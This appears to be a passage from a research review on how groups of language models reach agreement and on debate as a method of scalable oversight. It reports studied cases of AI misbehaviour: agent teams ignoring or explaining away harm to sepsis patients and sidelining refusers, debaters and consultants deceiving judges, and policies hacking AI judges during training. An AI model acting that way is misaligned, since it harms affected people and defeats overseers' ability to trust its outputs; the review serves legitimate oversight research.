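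For each set of questions, the five prompts and the original model lie close to one downward-sloping line on a graph of resistance against receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo call this line a frontier. Moving along it makes a model more likely to keep its own answer or more likely to adopt its peers' answer, but no better at telling right peers from wrong ones. They attribute this to the model having only its own answer and its peers' answers, which don't show who is right. An instruction can change which answer the model favours, but it adds no evidence about the question.

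More resistance helps only if the peers are wrong often enough. At the MMLU rates in the table, Reflection would improve accuracy only if the group was wrong in more than about two thirds of the disagreements in which either the model or the group is right (15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3) = 66%).

Reasoning first also falls on the line for GPQA and SimpleQA. On MMLU it lies above the line because of subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. In those subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, while neither changed much in subjects that depend on recalling facts. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the results, but a rater who knew only the rule assigned 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

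The higher receptivity may not mean that peers influenced the models more. The models had given their original wrong answers without reasoning, so once they could reason, they might have corrected some of them even without seeing their peers' answers. Soffer and colleagues, who found the drop to 6.7%, did not test whether reasoning also made the models less likely to accept a correct majority.

### How large a group can agree

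When no answer is better than another, following the majority is a simple way to reach agreement. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) tests how well this works in groups of up to 1,000 copies of one model. Half the copies started with opinion "k" and half with "z". The researchers chose meaningless letters because models given "yes" and "no" strongly preferred "yes". At each step, a program picked one copy at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt did not tell the copies to agree.

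For nearly all ten models, a version of the magnet formula that El and colleagues used for their communities described the choices well:

*P*(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*βm*))

Here *m* is the number of copies supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by the size of the group, and *β* is the "majority force". If 30 of 50 copies support k, *m* is 0.2. A copy then chooses k with probability 0.60 if *β* = 1, and 0.77 if *β* = 3.

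If *β* is below 1, no lasting majority forms. A larger *β* produces a majority, but not necessarily complete agreement. When nearly everyone supports k, each copy chooses z with probability of about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* copies has about *N* × e^(−2*β*) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when *β* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2.0 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000. Groups agree quickly when *β* is above this threshold, but below it the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially with group size.

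The majority force also tends to weaken as the group grows, while the threshold rises, and the two meet at the critical group size. This was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, appeared in Science Advances in 2026.

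De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain roughly 150 to 200 relationships and that informal groups rarely grow larger than that. The comparison is weak because Dunbar's number doesn't come from people doing this task. Someone who could read everyone's current choice might follow the majority in a much larger group. The experiment does show that the more capable of these models, all from 2023 and 2024, could agree on an arbitrary choice without a leader.

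This kind of agreement could also be harmful. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents can settle into a misaligned state through conformity alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses similar methods from physics to predict when this will happen.

### Why some groups never agree

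*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that even small groups often failed to agree on a number. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B had up to 50 rounds. Each copy started with a random number from 0 to 50. In each round, every copy proposed a number, gave a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop and all of them had the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

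The groups succeeded in 41.6% of runs, and most failed runs ran out of time rather than ending on an invalid number. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning Qwen3-14B that the group might contain saboteurs, when it contained none, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Actual saboteurs reduced success further, mainly by preventing agreement rather than by leading the group to an invalid number.

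These results are compatible with those of De Marzo and colleagues because the tasks are very different. With two options, one side gains a lead as soon as the first copy changes its opinion. With 51 possible numbers, four copies all start with different numbers 89% of the time, so there is usually no majority to follow. Copies that all change their numbers at once can also swap them and still disagree. For example, if one holds 12 and another 30, each may adopt the other's. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, only one copy changed its opinion at a time, and the program detected agreement without a vote.

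The two experiments also used different models. Berdoz and colleagues used two fairly small ones, and De Marzo and colleagues also found that weaker models failed to agree in groups of 50. Nobody has run the same models on both tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the task. In both experiments, agreement became harder as groups grew.

### When nobody takes responsibility

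A group can also go wrong without anyone giving up a correct answer, if each member assumes a problem is someone else's job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single models on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. When some members of a consulting team refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and kept working on it. Refusals by single models explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores.

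*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes with five Claude models. In one task, a single model or a team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14.

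In the ordinary team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, and all nine were copies of the same model. The team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the program written by a single copy. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only one to five for the two less capable models.

In a second task, the program had to recommend 50 news articles that attracted many views but included little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest safety gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's safety when working alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a team on another task.

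Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each run's records and note whether any model had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Models in teams did each of these less often than models working alone. When they did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

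The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Advantage over ordinary team | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
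| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single model's advantage. This figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the records already knew how many cases each program had missed. The researchers told it to support every label with a quotation, but knowing the outcome could still have affected what it looked for. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task, where they consistently mattered only for Opus 4.7.

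The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and authority to change any part. The safety document listed requirements that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It seems to have made the programmers' choices more cautious, though it did not make them test more often. Using both was the most reliable remedy on the two programming tasks, but on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

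Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable on the news task. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. The lead and the document also worked best together for Opus 4.1 on ten consulting tasks, where the lead worked outside the normal chain of command. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so these remedies may work differently in teams of other models.

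## Whether watching a debate makes a judge more accurate

A judged debate, unlike a discussion group or a team of models, leaves the decision to someone who usually knows less than the debaters. To test whether debates help, researchers give judges questions with known answers and measure how often they choose correctly after reading a debate. The results depend largely on what else the judge can see. Debates have helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. When judges had the same information as the debaters, some became more accurate and others did not.

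### What a debate has to beat

A judge who is right 80% of the time after a debate might have been right just as often without it, so many experiments also have judges answer alone. The other common comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one side. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and the judge could question the consultant. They designed it as a worst case of training models on human approval, which can teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

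This is a weak baseline, because a judge who believed everything the consultant said would be right only 50% of the time. In what researchers call open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, so if it were right 90% of the time, the same judge would be too. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person using a chatbot has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

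### Short debates that did not help

The first experiments used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to defend a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The questions came from the QuALITY collection, which several later experiments also used. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story.

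The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the whole story in front of them but no time to read it. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that both hurried and careful readers had found tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations added. Adding the arguments as well did not help, and judges were then right 71.7% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

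The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so neither side could point out the other's mistakes. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), other writers added a rebuttal to each argument. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each decision. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. These differences could easily be due to chance. Rewarding judges for abstaining when they were less than 75% sure did not reveal any benefit from the arguments either.

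### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues then ran debates in which only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were exact. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, with a small penalty for each extra round.

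Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The difference in accuracy is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy about four months after the first debates, and different people took part at different times, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

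An opponent seems to have helped by quoting evidence that the judge might not get from a dishonest consultant. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had not made good use of the available evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expected more skilled debaters to make debate more accurate, and more skilled consultants to make consultancy less accurate.

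When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also bad at arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did this, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

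*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a later project with two pilots in which people with no programming experience judged arguments about what a piece of code would do. The researchers dropped this project too, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Researchers can't test whether debate protects judges from deception if the models don't deceive them.

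In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made model debaters more convincing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Each debate or consultancy lasted three rounds and had a limit of 900 words in total, so judges had the same amount to read in both. The table gives the percentage of right answers in both experiments.

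| Judges | Debaters or consultants | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | – | 80 | 78 |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Models (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

These are the strongest results in favour of debate. Human judges became much more accurate, and a model judge that had been guessing became right three times out of four. The human judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their verdicts. They were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. But a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so the debates did not convey everything that mattered.

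The judges also knew which quotations were genuine, a safeguard that many real disputes lack. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### More persuasive debaters, and judges who ask questions

If training rewards debaters for winning, they will become more persuasive, whether or not that makes judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this without training any models. They made 20 debaters out of four models by varying how many versions of each argument the model wrote and whether another model criticised the drafts. The debaters then played a tournament, and Khan and colleagues calculated an Elo rating for each, as chess organisations do for players. The probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

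*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are their ratings. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should therefore win about 64% of the time.

Each debater had two further ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate if the debater was highly rated. But judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because selecting the most persuasive argument helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for right answers, so there is more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

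This supports the hope that competition favours the truth, but picking the most persuasive of 16 arguments applies only mild pressure. It selects from arguments the model might have made anyway, whereas training could teach the model new tactics.

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they only read the transcript or could also ask questions and comment after each round, though interacting should have helped them direct the debate toward whatever they were unsure about. Judges most often chose the wrong answer because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

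### When the judge has the same information

A debater can know more than a judge because it has read a text that the judge can't see. But people supervising a very capable model might have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested both situations with nine sets of questions. Three sets had a text that only the debaters could read. Five covered subjects including mathematics, logic and science and had no hidden text, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

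When the consultant had to defend an assigned answer, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task. Whether they were more accurate with debate than when answering alone depended on the task. On the hidden-text questions, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although all of them did better still when they read the text themselves. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

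Most changes to the format had little effect. One round worked as well as three, and it didn't matter whether the debaters spoke in turn or at the same time. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or tended to make them less accurate. The researchers suggest that the weak judges may have relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate. More persuasive debaters made judges slightly more accurate, but the effect was weaker than in Khan and colleagues' experiment and appeared mainly when there was a hidden text.

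The researchers also had the consultant, or one of the debaters, defend the answer it would have chosen itself. Debate then lost its lead in overall accuracy. Open consultancy did better on the hidden-text questions, and the two were about equal on the others. But judges accepted a consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, whereas in debates they rejected wrong answers much more often.

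Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. In a consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of its answers, right or wrong, and so makes the right decision 86% of the time. In a debate, the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and rejects 45% of the wrong ones. The judge then makes the right decision only 83.7% of the time, but catches nine times as many of the model's mistakes. That can be better for training, because a judge that accepts nearly everything will reward a model for whatever mistakes it already makes.

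Elasky and Nakasako found much less support for debate in *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (February 2026). Their debaters wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles, and the judge could accept or reject any of them. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge the solutions without arguments worked as well as or better than either format in nearly every condition.

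The biggest problem arose when both debaters were wrong. In programming tasks with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the judge's verdicts in these cases were right 62% of the time after two separate consultancies, but only 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. This problem cannot appear in experiments that always give one debater the right answer.

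### A critic that knows more than the judge

The same two researchers and a third got better results a few months later, in the May 2026 experiments of Elasky and colleagues. Only the proposer wrote a solution. The critic was another copy of the same model, and each gave two speeches before the weaker judge decided. The experiments compared debate with open consultancy on 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

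Elasky and colleagues measured the judge with macro-F1, because accuracy can reward a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × (times the judge rightly gave the verdict) / (times the judge gave it + times it was the right verdict)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Another judge accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is only ten points higher, at 80%, but its macro-F1 is nearly twice as high, at 0.76.

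The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1. It also shows how often, in a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, the judge checked the solution for itself, for instance by working through an example.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
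| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and made no detectable difference to the other two. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score for the largest Qwen pair and reduced debate's lead to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. Adding a second independent consultant did not eliminate that lead, so the critic's benefit did not come only from giving the judge more text.

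Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for incorrect solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A critic might point to an input on which a program fails, or to an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. The judge can check such an objection without being able to solve the whole problem.

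Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to make a judge more accurate. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better at this than a judge that saw only the solution. These judges also checked much less with a critic present, and tended to summarise its disagreement as if it were testimony.

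The critic's advantage over the judge distinguished the three pairs for which debate worked from the two for which it failed. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone is not enough for debate to work.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. If the critic is no better than the judge, even a careful judge has little to learn from it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show what would happen if a good critic faced a judge that didn't check. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

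In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within three points of the critic's, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as holding the debate. The judge would matter more if the critic had been trained in a way that encouraged misleading the judge, but these critics weren't rewarded in training for winning.

When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its macro-F1 was not significantly different from its score after a full debate. In the successful pairs, the two formats led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Once the critic has named an input that breaks the program, the judge can test it, and further argument rarely changes the verdict. In practice, this makes debate very similar to giving the judge a written criticism, as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT. In theory, debate needs many rounds to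 narrow a large dispute to one small claim, but perhaps none of these tasks was complicated enough to require that.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often already have an opinion about the questions they judge, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. Carro, Mester and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with 507 people and eight language models. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. About half of the human judges started with a correct general belief about the subject, and half with a false one.

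One subject was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who wrongly believes that these aircraft never existed is likely to think that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Judges first chose between two such statements. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

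The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges became more confident. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate can correct people's beliefs.

Chance would not easily explain the improvement, but the final result is modest. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 judges, and coin tosses would fairly often do as well. Because the judges started below 50%, even answering at random the second time would have improved their average. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy is also small enough to be chance. After the debate, other judges answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject, to test whether their general belief had changed. They were right 58.4% of the time, which again isn't clearly better than guessing.

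Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after a debate, first for models with no special instructions, then for models told to hold a particular belief. That belief was true in half the cases, so the second set of scores starts near 50%.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
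| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |

Only three of these changes are unlikely to be due to chance: GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with one. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly misses that standard. It did about as badly after a consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. Among the small open models, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

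Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had little to gain because they already had most of the facts. A debate may help more when it supplies missing information than when it has to change a judge's mind. This would explain why the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which could not have known the hidden story, improved so much. The results with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret because the prompt told each model to answer from a given viewpoint but to change its mind if the debate gave a strong enough reason. A model that kept a false belief may only have been following instructions.

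In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues also divided human and model judges by prior belief, into a mainstream and a sceptical group. According to Carro and colleagues, both studies found that models with no assigned belief ended up more accurate than people. Models with an assigned identity or belief did better than both people and ordinary models in Rahman and colleagues' study, but ended close to human accuracy in the later one. Human judges improved more in the later study, but they also started from a lower level. Each human judge in that study saw only one debate, so nothing learned from an earlier debate could affect their verdict.

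### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, combining their verdicts should help. Carro and colleagues regrouped the people who had read debates into small panels and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debates and in 62.5% afterwards. They also tried weighted voting, in which each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence. If two judges choose A with confidence 40 and 30 and a third chooses B with confidence 90, B wins by 90 to 70. With this method, the panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards.

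This is the highest accuracy that any group of human judges reached in the study, but the percentages are based on 72 panels, so weighting the votes changed the final result for a net of only two panels. Letting people talk to each other after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

Discussion among judges can undo a correct verdict. Panels of three or seven models read a debate, exchanged arguments and then voted again. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority often gave way to the majority, and did so more often when they were right. In panels of three, minority judges whose assigned belief was true switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those whose belief was false switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. The difference arose even though the judges with true beliefs were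 more confident.

When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% when it could remain divided, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models with different assigned personas. In panels of seven, judges in the minority who held the right answer gave it up 11.1% of the time, and those who held a wrong answer switched to the right one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so it isn't clear which change caused the reversal.

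### How large the gap can be

Debate is meant for judges who are much weaker than the debaters, but a judge who is too weak may not follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability is moderate, based on the pattern they see among their model judges. The Google DeepMind results fit this idea, since the weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters were both more accurate without debate on text-only questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study are an exception, because they improved with debate even though they presumably had the largest gap. But people and small language models differ in many other ways, and Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap while keeping everything else the same.

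In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to measure the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. They tested four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a war game. Elasky and colleagues report that overseers succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one that then supervises the next. In this setup, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap.

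A judge can still gain more from a stronger debater even while catching it less often. Suppose a judge alone is right 50% of the time on hard questions and 80% on easier ones, and debates raise these figures to 65% and 85%. The judge gains 15 points on the hard questions and only 5 on the easier ones, but still gets 35% of the hard ones wrong. Experiments that compare a judge with and without a debate measure the improvement. Engels and colleagues instead measured how often oversight succeeds, which matters more to someone relying on the judge to stop a dangerous mistake.

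Very weak judges may also need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with an exchange in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 work through their disagreement step by step toward a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that weak judges can check a consensus more easily than they can choose between sophisticated opposing arguments, whereas stronger judges learn from the conflict. However, if both models in the cooperative format share a mistake, they can reach a consensus on it.

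## Whether debate still works when models are trained to win it

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most researchers who study judged debate have used models that weren't trained to debate. A few have now trained debaters to test whether having an opponent prevents judge hacking, and whether the training also improves a model's answers.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

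In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts each task several times. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics problems, a program can set the reward by comparing the policy's final answer with the known one. Many tasks have no known answer, so developers may have another language model judge the attempts, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

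The policy is rewarded for convincing the judge, and giving better answers may not be the easiest way to do that. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which is 66% of all its answers. If the policy improves until it is right 70% of the time, the judge accepts 72%. If it instead learns a confident style that makes the judge accept 80% of its wrong answers, the judge accepts 86%, so training will favour the style even though it makes the policy no more accurate.

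Wang (2026) observed this on a small scale in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using two small Qwen2.5 policies and grade-school word problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy explained every step fluently but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it. The table shows the smaller policy's results over 150 training steps, on problems it had not trained on.

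| Source of the reward | Policy's accuracy (%) | Answers the judge accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| True answers | 33 → 32 | – |

The smaller policy did not improve even when the reward came from the true answers, so its lack of progress cannot be due to the judges. However, the judges could have caused its losses, which were largest with the weakest judge. The larger policy gained about five points when the reward came from the true answers, but showed no detectable gain with any judge.

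### Debaters with assigned answers

The first attempt to train debaters for a judge, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, did not make the judge more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did improve judge accuracy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Untrained debaters had also helped most on this kind of task.

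The debater, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, practised against copies of itself. At each of its turns, a program sampled two speeches, continued the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's side. Training then favoured the speech that led to higher confidence. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts on earlier debates.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves.

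Rebuttals seem to have contributed little to debate's advantage over consultancy. Averaged over different stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, so most of the advantage came from seeing the evidence for both answers.

The judge in this experiment was a larger model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. The debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiment could not test whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

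### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics. The policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions for each. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The policy began slightly below that and soon overtook it.

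In each debate, the solver reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. The critic read it, also reasoned in private, and wrote a short critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The true answers were not used in training, only to measure its results.

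Users would see only the solver's first response, as in Irving and colleagues' proposal. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same policy. One used the same judge without a critic, and the other used the true answers as the reward, which shows roughly how much the policy could have improved.

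| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training with the true answers raised peak accuracy 4.67 points above training with the judge alone, and adding the critic raised it 2.11 points. Kenton and colleagues therefore report that debate recovered 45% of the gap (2.11 / 4.67). This percentage is uncertain because they trained with the true answers only once. They also put the probability that debate had a higher peak than training with the judge alone at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

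### Whether the judge stays reliable

To see whether the policy was hacking the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

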